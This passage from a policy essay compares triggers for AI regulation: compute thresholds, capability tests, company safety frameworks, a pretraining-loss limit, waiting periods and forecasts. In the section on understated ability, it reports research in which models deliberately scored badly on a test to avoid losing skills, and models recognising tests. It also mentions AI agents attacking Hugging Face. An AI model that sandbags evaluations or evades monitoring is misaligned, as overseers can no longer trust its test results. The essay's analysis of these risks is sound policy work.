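A single rate may also be misleading. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an illustration with invented numbers, one change to a model's design improves efficiency fourfold at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP. A rate measured at the frontier could therefore overstate how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls for a small laboratory, which may also lack the frontier companies' unpublished methods.

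Even at the slowest rate in the table, a regulator must lower the compute threshold every year to keep covering the same ability. But the growing number of models is a reason to raise it. No single threshold can solve both problems, because the compute used per model is rising while the compute needed for a given ability is falling. The tonnage limits in the EU's chemicals law don't have this problem, because a tonne of a given chemical does not become more toxic each year.

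### Ability that the count leaves out

Reasoning training makes compute a less reliable predictor of danger, even when the law counts every operation. In this stage, a developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and reinforces the approaches that work. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan's examples include three Claude Sonnet models that predicted text almost equally well after their first stage of training, although each scored higher than the last on tests of ability. Two models with the same total compute can therefore differ considerably in ability, depending on how their developers divided that compute between the stages.

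Distillation transfers ability from one model to another by training a smaller model to imitate a larger model's answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples, mostly from its reasoning model R1, and greatly improved several existing small models. The small models benefited from the large model's training, but their own training compute hardly increased.

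Lawmakers can count some of the compute used outside a model's original training run. The EU's AI Act includes compute used to generate training data, while SB 53 mentions later changes to an existing model but not distillation from another one. Neither approach works well when a company distils a competitor's model by collecting answers through the competitor's public service, because the company may not know how much compute the original model took.

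Training compute excludes the compute used at run time, when people use the finished model. A user can let a model reason for longer, or run many copies and keep the best result. Suppose a model breaks into a certain network in 5 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. Running many copies works well for hacking because the attacker can easily tell which attempt worked. The Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of agents. A developer cannot know before training how many copies somebody will run.

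### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these objections. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the thresholds "not perfect" but among the best ways to pick out potentially high-risk models for further scrutiny. Koessler and colleagues would use them the same way. On this view, crossing the threshold should lead to a notification and a test, and only a bad result should lead to anything burdensome.

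In the earlier comparison of rules, which used invented figures, a test with an 80 percent hit rate and a 10 percent false-alarm rate reduced the expected cost to 9.48 per period. Suppose the regulator instead tests only models above a compute threshold, that 95 percent of the dangerous cases and 30 percent of the harmless ones exceed it, and that the errors of the two stages are independent. The combined hit rate falls to 76 percent and the false-alarm rate to 3 percent. The expected cost is then 8.73, slightly better than testing every model, and the regulator also spends less on tests.

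If the filter sends only 80 percent of dangerous models on to testing, the expected cost rises to 10.60, which is worse than testing every model. The filter has to send on at least 89 percent to be worthwhile, unless the savings on tests are large. A model below the threshold is never tested, however good the test is, so a first filter can raise many false alarms but must miss few dangerous models. Kaplan's finding is therefore a more serious problem for the defence than the forecasts of hundreds of models above the thresholds.

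*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which experts wrote at the governor's request, considered compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on the cost of building a model. But for most purposes it advised combining compute with other measures, such as the results of risk evaluations, which measure danger more directly, or a model's number of users, which affects how much harm it can do. It also recommended that lawmakers be able to replace a measure that stops working, not just adjust the threshold. SB 53 added a revenue test, which reflects a company's ability to pay for compliance more than the nature of its models.

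Some newer proposals in California rely less on compute. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a proposed ballot measure under which a state commission would regulate companies that are large enough, by a measure such as valuation or spending, and have AI systems above a capability threshold that the commission sets. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a November 2026 state report that recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout a model's training and use. Rules for all companies would cover models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which the compute threshold misses, but they would also apply to the small developers that the threshold was meant to spare. The burden on those developers would depend on how demanding the baseline standards were.

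## Measured and forecast capability as triggers

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 seem to fall below California's compute threshold. Anthropic still tests its new models for dangerous abilities because its own policy calls for it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies. Testing measures danger more directly than compute does, but a poor test can produce either kind of error.

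### From test to safeguard

All three companies use if-then commitments, which tie safeguards to a model's test results. Testers often use a version of the model without its usual refusals, because refusals may make a model appear less capable than it is.

| Framework | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy of early 2025 | The model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon | "ASL-3" safeguards: filters against misuse and tighter security for the weights |
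| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": the model could make existing routes to severe harm easier. "Critical": it could open new ones | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons | Tighter security, and a written argument before release that the risk is acceptable |

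OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at just over 50 casualties or $1 billion, so OpenAI's framework could exclude dangers that California considers catastrophic.

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, like the yellow-light thresholds in wildlife plans. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for hacking without reaching the critical level. The alert gave the company some time to prepare, which a single threshold would not have done.

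### Claude Opus 4 and the "cannot rule it out" standard

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. This put the burden of proof on the company, so a model could need ASL-3 safeguards even though nobody had shown it was dangerous.

That happened with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic's system card, the report it published with the model, describes a trial in which small groups of people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 percent on average. Those who could also use Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 42 percent, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent.

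Opus 4 raised scores about 2.5-fold, but each group had only eight to ten people, and the averages for the internet and Opus 4 groups each had a margin of 13 points. If both averages were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model.

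Anthropic added filters that block conversations about making such weapons, and security measures such as a limit on how fast data can leave its network, which makes the model's weights harder to steal. The best public figures on the filters' drawbacks come from a research version that Anthropic described in early 2025. It increased computation by 23.7 percent and refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. A version from January 2026 increased computation by only about 1 percent.

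These costs are small compared with the possible loss. If the safeguards cost $100 million a year and would prevent half of a $1 trillion loss (both figures are invented), they are worth using when the yearly chance of that loss is above one in 5,000. The decision was reasonable unless Anthropic had grounds to believe the danger was extremely unlikely.

Nobody can yet say whether it was a false alarm, because Opus 4 was never on sale without the safeguards. The trial measured written plans, but someone with a good plan still has to obtain materials and make the weapon work. Very few people try, so even a model that greatly helped them might lead to no attack for years.

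Other companies have since published the weights of models with comparable general ability, and users can run these models without such filters. No biological catastrophe has followed. This is weak evidence of a false alarm, because 18 months without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly chance above about 86 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Anthropic's announcement said the company might remove the safeguards if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It extended them to later models instead. The condition for removal is hard to meet under this standard because once models score near the top of a test, the test cannot show that any of them is safe, and every new model sets off the trigger. If safeguards were required only after proof of danger, the same uninformative test would lead to misses.

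### What the revisions changed

Companies can also rewrite their triggers. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind tightened its framework that September, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and extending its reviews to some models it uses only internally.

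Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy. Earlier versions generally committed it to holding back a model if the required safeguards were not ready, though it could lower its requirements if a competitor reached a dangerous ability without comparable safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and makes a delay depend partly on whether Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. A test result can therefore more easily meet the threshold without leading to the original response, which makes misses more likely.

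In return, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models. In April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects part of its board, the power to request an external review of these reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, was the fifth version in less than five months.

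*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the extra transparency but notes that this still relies largely on self-reporting. GovAI thinks admitting constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the revision broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points seem right. An honest policy is easier to judge, but a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes expensive offers little protection when it matters most.

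The policy still had some effect. In November 2026 Anthropic activated part of it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. CNN reported the decision in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A pause in general release does not by itself stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

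### A limit on pretraining loss

Also in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger that several companies could share. It relies mainly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it receives further training. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The developer averages this over text the model has not seen. A lower loss means better predictions. At a loss of 0.90, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 41 percent, and at 0.69 about 50 percent. Researchers often express loss as perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss.

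Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki, who expected "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but did not know what they would be. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading the reasoning that models write out. The proposal includes a signal, a response and a condition for ending that response, but no exact limit and nobody to judge whether a company has crossed it.

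Pachocki also published the losses of 13 OpenAI models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Setting the limit 0.01 too high or too low would have meant acting more than five months too early or too late at the old rate, but would mean a little over three weeks at the new one.

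On December 4, Kaplan replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve and arguing that a limit on loss would have three drawbacks. The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that includes reasoning training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists his examples with scores on an index of general capability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
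|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. If capability is a fair guide to danger, stopping GPT-4.5 would be a false alarm compared with allowing o3, which could be a miss. The three Claude Sonnet models mentioned earlier show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with scores of 130, 133 and 140.

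Kaplan chose these examples to show the weakness, so they are not a fair sample of how often loss misleads. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that, over longer periods, improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. A defender of the limit could also reply that GPT-4.5 had much less reasoning training than o3. With the same training it might have overtaken o3, so it may have been worth stopping because of the capability it could have gained.

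The dispute therefore depends partly on how much further reinforcement learning can take companies' existing models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit on loss alone would have barely slowed OpenAI's progress in that period. Pretraining has improved rapidly again since GPT-5.3, so such a limit would now restrict more of the progress.

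Kaplan also warned that a limit could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. The trigger would then cause some of the misses it was meant to prevent. He favours combining measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also mentioned "other measurements", so the two proposals differ less than the examples suggest.

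### Comparing and gaming the loss

Companies also measure loss in different ways. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company's software splits the text into 1,000 tokens, the average loss is 0.90. If another's splits it into 1,300, the average is 0.69, within the range that worried Pachocki. The second company would get a false alarm only because of how it splits the text. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are not hard. The companies would also need to test on the same text, but each now uses its own code.

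Deliberate manipulation is harder to fix. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), an assessment by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, and it would comply with any limit despite being extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but a company could use subtler ones, such as training data that raises the loss without weakening the abilities the company cares about. Such gaming produces misses. It can also be unclear what counts as gaming, since a company might change its training objective for good reasons.

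Loss can also mislead when nobody is cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, for a wide class of language models, a model that is highly confident and correct on a long enough text will also have inputs it probably gets wrong, with almost no effect on perplexity. Because loss is averaged over many tokens, it can hide a specific weakness, and perhaps a specific danger.

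Larsen and colleagues worry most about advances that companies discover but do not use. Under a limit on trained models, researchers could keep finding better training methods. If the limit ended, or somebody stole the methods, capabilities could quickly rise to nearly the level they would have reached without the limit. The catastrophe would then come later but with less warning. They still support the proposal, because a delay is harmful overall only if the later acceleration outweighs the time gained, and because companies could improve an initial standard over time. They would prefer the proposal to restrict research on pretraining methods too.

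### Thresholds in law and a waiting period

In September, before the dispute over loss, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing frontier AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for safety research.

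*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The proposals include capability thresholds that a government agency would enforce, so a company could no longer escape a threshold by revising its own policy, as Anthropic did in February. The agency would still depend on tests, so the law alone would not address a model that performs worse in a test than in use.

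The speed limit needs less measurement. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version. Completing the model triggers the wait, so nobody has to predict how dangerous it is. The wait would be the same for harmless and dangerous models, so false alarms would be common, but each would cause a limited delay. Testers could still miss a danger during the wait. A company might also avoid the wait by calling a new model an update, unless the law defined the difference.

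Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the waiting period into the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI could automate AI research. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

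That is well short of the year or two that Amodei had hoped to gain. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. But in these two results, the longer wait produced less delay per day of waiting, so the required wait could be longer. The figures also depend on the model's assumptions about how AI speeds up research. Even a short wait could be worthwhile, though, if it gives testers time to find a fault before the new AI model starts writing its successor's code.

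### When models understate their ability

A capability threshold gives a model that recognises it a reason to perform badly. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI, demonstrated this in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). Its researchers asked models to do well on an arithmetic test. In some runs, the models came across a document saying that developers would remove the models' arithmetic skills if they scored above 50 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99 percent when a high score was an advantage and 34 percent when it would lead to the removal of those skills. OpenAI's o1 fell from 82 percent to 62 percent.

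The researchers had put the document where the models would find it, so the experiment shows that models can do this but not how often they do. A model may also score badly because testers gave it poor tools or too little time. Both cases produce a miss, whereas a test much easier than the real task tends to produce a false alarm.

Recognising a test can change how a model behaves as well as the ability it shows. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be being tested in about 13 percent of conversations with an automated auditor. A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it, which testers would find much harder to detect. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests as loss falls, so test results may become less reliable as the danger grows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that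 such awareness may be more common, and models' hidden abilities stronger, than the company believes.

Honest tests are also becoming less informative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in November that the abilities involved in AI research are getting harder to measure. Amodei's speed limit is meant to control these abilities, which is a good reason not to tie it to a test score.

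### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has checked some of Anthropic's conclusions as an outside reviewer. In 2025, it reviewed an early report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users or developers and broadly agreed that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from October, is much less reassuring about Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended aims was low.

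METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared to outsiders.

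This makes the "cannot rule it out" standard hard to apply consistently. If Anthropic had to rule out misalignment before using a model, METR's review implies that the present evidence would be insufficient and the trigger would be met. If it only had to show that catastrophe was unlikely, METR's best guess would let it continue. The first rule risks a long halt over a harmless model, while the second risks missing a dangerous one as soon as models are capable enough that their limited ability no longer protects people. Anthropic's argument is most vulnerable to tests that understate ability, because a hidden increase in ability would remove METR's main reason for agreeing.

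### Forecasts of when abilities will arrive

Regulators could also act on forecasts of abilities that no model has yet. Such forecasts have included large errors in both directions. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have excellent prediction records, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. A rule that took effect only once these forecasters expected the result would have come too late.

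The AI Futures Project at first made the opposite mistake. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI rapidly taking over AI research. When the forecasters checked its predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had been only about 65 percent as fast as predicted. A response timed by the scenario would have come too early, although responding early can still be worthwhile if the danger is real.

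Forecasts can also change faster than legislatures can respond. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that year moved up to 2047. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, of November 10, 2026, made a sharper revision. All the forecasters involved now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Before the update, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

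The main new evidence behind the forecasts was an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. If that estimate is too high, the forecasts that rely on it will all be too early, so a regulator could learn little from their agreement.

Other forecasters expect much slower change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of April and May 2026, the median expert expected AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047, assuming it happens this century. The gap partly reflects different questions and dates, because this milestone is broader than replacing AI researchers and the panel answered before the summer's acceleration. Even so, the choice of forecasters and milestone would largely determine when a forecast-triggered law took effect. If the trigger were even odds of a transformative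 ability within three years, the AI Futures Project's forecast would meet it now, and the panel's would not for about two decades.

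## Legitimacy: who may act on a forecast, and who pays for waiting

If a law took effect whenever a chosen panel of forecasters became worried enough, a developer could fairly ask what entitles a government to halt its work because of an estimate. If the law instead waited for an accident, the people hurt in it could ask why nobody had protected them. Both complaints are partly about accuracy, so better forecasts would make them rarer, but they are also about legitimacy, meaning whether the people a rule affects have good reason to accept it.

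### The SB 1047 veto

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, a well-known case of a politician rejecting AI safety rules for lack of evidence. The bill covered models based on the amount and cost of their training compute. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that this ignored whether people used a model in risky settings or for critical decisions. He added that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

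But Newsom also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, a study of where its abilities are heading. That is a forecast, so he was rejecting one badly chosen forecast trigger, not forecast triggers in general. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and others would help with the analysis. Their work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

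Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had made a purer case for waiting, telling Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", according to Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms*. In a statement on the California State Senate website, he said he wanted safeguards while there was still a chance to act before a catastrophe.

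Nobody in these exchanges specified how much evidence would be enough. A demand for evidence without a threshold is not a trigger, because no finding is certain to satisfy it.

### The argument for waiting

The case for incident triggers can be set out in four steps:

1. A government should coerce people only on evidence that they can examine and dispute.
2. Observed harm provides such evidence.
3. Forecasts do not.
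4. So coercive rules should wait for harm.

Requiring evidence that people can dispute protects them from officials who act on prejudice or as a favour to a competitor. Yet governments routinely restrict people who have hurt nobody, as when the police stop a drunk driver before a crash. A defender of waiting can answer that thousands of earlier crashes support the prediction and that anyone can look up the figures. That is a good answer, but it concedes that a law may rest on a prediction as long as the evidence is public.

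How much evidence a rule needs also depends on how much it restricts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* separates "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. The paper accepts that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a ban. In a 2024 article that the paper criticises, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers asked for a high standard of evidence when policy is "highly committal". The two sides therefore disagree less about halting AI development than their language suggests.

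Observed harm is public evidence only if somebody discloses it. In February 2023, Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat, threatened some of its users. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. A reporting duty would help, but it would not stop people from treating a lack of harm as evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and the paper notes that this record led engineers to neglect warnings. By the earlier formula for quiet records, nine successes rule out only a failure rate above 28 percent per flight.

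Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are prominent defenders of the claim that forecasts provide no public evidence. Their book *AI Snake Oil* calls it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, because nobody has past data to calibrate the estimate. This objection is convincing against a bare number, such as a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030, but weaker against test results. Anthropic published the scores and group sizes from its weapons-planning trial of Claude Opus 4, so anyone could see how uncertain the result was. But outsiders would struggle to repeat the trial without Anthropic's help, so they could dispute the evidence but not fully check it.

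A government that accepts published tests as evidence can regulate before anyone is hurt and still give reasons that people can examine. The argument for waiting then applies mainly to forecasts that nobody outside a company or ministry can check. Even for those forecasts, some emergency powers let officials act first and justify their actions soon afterwards.

### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also argues that a high standard of proof can prevent anyone from gathering the evidence needed to meet it. If developers need not test their models or keep records until a regulator has shown harm, the regulator may never be able to show it. The EPA was in this position with existing chemicals for decades. Companies also have legal reasons not to write dangers down. The paper quotes a legal website's warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault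 could later help someone sue the company.

The paper's remedy is 15 measures that produce information without restricting any particular use of AI. Among other things, developers would register frontier models, assess their risks, record their compute and report incidents. By the paper's count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 as of February 2025, and the US had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. California and New York have since passed laws that require incident reports.

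These measures are a good answer to people who want more evidence, but they have drawbacks. The paper calls the harm from registering too many developers "practically negligible", which is probably right if registering means filling in a short form. Independent audits cost more, and a developer may worry that its disclosures will lead to lawsuits or stricter rules. The paper replies that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is less reassuring to a developer who expects them to misread it. The measures also achieve little if nobody uses the information they produce.

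Evidence can also come from outside the companies. Researchers who try to break a model's safeguards may violate the developer's terms of use, so a law could protect those who do it in good faith and report what they find. People who disagree about when evidence of danger will appear can still agree beforehand on what should happen if it does.

The paper also compares Lofgren's letter with 1965 testimony to Congress that opposed action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and with a 1990 paper that called climate science too uncertain for drastic action. The resemblance shows how easily an industry can misuse a demand for evidence. But people who rightly doubted a danger, such as the swine flu pandemic feared in 1976, could have used much the same words, so the resemblance does not show that the demand is mistaken for AI.

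### The argument for acting on forecasts

The opposing argument starts from the people at risk:

1. Nobody may expose other people to a grave risk without their consent.
2. The people whom a dangerous AI model could hurt have not consented.
3. A rule that waits for harm makes its first victims the price of proof.
4. So rules should act on forecasts.

If every risk required individual consent, nobody could drive, because no driver asks every pedestrian for permission. Defenders of the argument can limit it to grave risks and accept a democratic decision in place of individual consent. A legislature can then accept the dangers of driving on behalf of pedestrians, most of whom also benefit from cars. But it could also accept the dangers of AI and wait for an incident before acting. The principle therefore supports making a public decision about the risk, but it doesn't favor a particular trigger.

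People who choose to use AI may consent to its risks, but those risks also fall on people who don't use it. A patient in a hospital that criminals shut down with Tern may never have used it. Elections don't give everyone at risk a say either, because many of them cannot vote where the developers are. Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California, so the governor of one state was deciding about risks to people everywhere. Opponents can reply that people everywhere would also lose the benefits of a delayed model without being asked.

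Waiting for proof of danger can lead to deaths. As Sunstein's objection to precaution implies, so can a rule that holds back a useful model, though nobody will ever identify the victims. A defender of early action can answer that a delay of a few months usually does less damage than a catastrophe, and that a government can compensate a developer for a false alarm but cannot compensate the dead. This answer is convincing for a short delay over a grave danger but weak for a long halt over a modest risk, so it cannot justify acting on every forecast.

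### Who pays under each rule

Two rules can have the same average cost and still hurt different people. In the earlier invented example, the forecast rule and the incident rule both cost 9.48 per period if about 71 percent of catastrophes follow a usable warning incident. Suppose developers and their customers pay for the responses, while victims bear the remaining loss.

| Who pays | Forecast rule | Incident rule |
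|---|---|---|
| Developers and customers | 2.28 | 0.87 |
| Victims | 7.20 | 8.61 |
| Total | 9.48 | 9.48 |

Moving from the forecast rule to the incident rule saves developers and customers about 1.4 per period and costs victims the same amount. The total cost is the same under both rules, but anyone who thinks those who profit from a risk should pay to control it has a reason to prefer the forecast rule. A government could reduce the difference by making developers insure against harm, but a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer or developer could pay.

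### Who holds the evidence

Developers run most of the tests, sell the models and sometimes ask for the rules. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues describe in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* how much less regulators know than the companies they oversee. In 2023, for example, Dario Amodei warned publicly about biological risks from advanced AI, but Anthropic did not publish the internal studies behind the warning. The US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget was $10 million, while Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone was 400 times as large.

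Gailmard and colleagues point out that companies have motives both to resist regulation and to seek it as protection from competitors. They add that some companies exaggerate what their AI can do, which misleads investors and regulators. A warning that a model is dangerously capable can therefore also serve as advertising. When Anthropic asks for capability thresholds or holds back a model, critics can suspect it of hype or of trying to burden smaller rivals.

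A warning can be true even if the company giving it has a motive to exaggerate. Two useful tests are whether the proposed rule would burden the company that wants it and whether an outsider has checked the evidence. Amodei's proposed law would restrict Anthropic's own models, which counts against the suspicion of exaggeration, though a large company can afford paperwork that might ruin a small one. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, which drew on unpublished examples, shows why outside checks matter.

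Academic experts may have conflicts of interest too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* cites research showing that a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. The paper also finds that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 article on evidence-based policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose. A note later added to the article states that several authors had unlisted affiliations but does not name the companies.

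Gailmard and colleagues propose a national system for reporting harmful events to reduce the developers' advantage. Companies would have to report a narrow set of severe events and could report milder ones voluntarily, since a broad and vague duty might overwhelm officials with poor reports. The system would improve incident triggers most. Regulators would still depend on the developers' tests for dangers that have not yet caused a harmful event.

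### Which victims count

Incident triggers favour victims whom people notice. When an attack closes a hospital, reporters can name the patients and the day it happened. If an AI system instead caused doctors to miss one treatable illness in every 10,000 patients, they would miss 5,000 illnesses among 50 million patients. That is a hundred times the 50 casualties in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but these cases would not qualify because the casualties must come from a single incident.

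Some real harms are hard to see for similar reasons. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* notes that developers can fairly easily train a language model not to express open prejudice, but that subtler biases remain in how it describes different groups. Researchers also work mostly in a few countries and may overlook harms elsewhere, such as those related to caste in India.

Sympathy for victims matters as well as visibility, as Gill Whitehead's point about incidents involving children suggests. Children need special protection, but a legislature that waits to see who gets hurt may do much less for adults with the same injuries. Writing the trigger in advance reduces this bias because legislators must define the harm before they know the victims. Forecasts are also biased, towards the vivid risks that Sunstein thought people notice first.

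### False alarms and compliance

A government that acts on forecasts will raise false alarms, and people may then ignore its next warning. Most of the research on this concerns official tornado warnings in the US, roughly three-quarters of which are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analysed casualties from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. The data covered only casualties, so they could not show directly that people had ignored warnings.

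For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. Their estimates imply that residents' odds of taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower if the share of warnings that were false alarms in their county was 10 percentage points higher. Yet the actual share did not predict how common residents thought false alarms were, so it is unclear why it would affect their behaviour. The response rate was only 11 percent, and the researchers urge significant caution.

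A larger study did not find the effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern US. On average, 87 percent of the warnings in the respondents' counties had been false, but respondents guessed 39 percent. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people there had acted on a warning. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report acting, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely also notice more false alarms.

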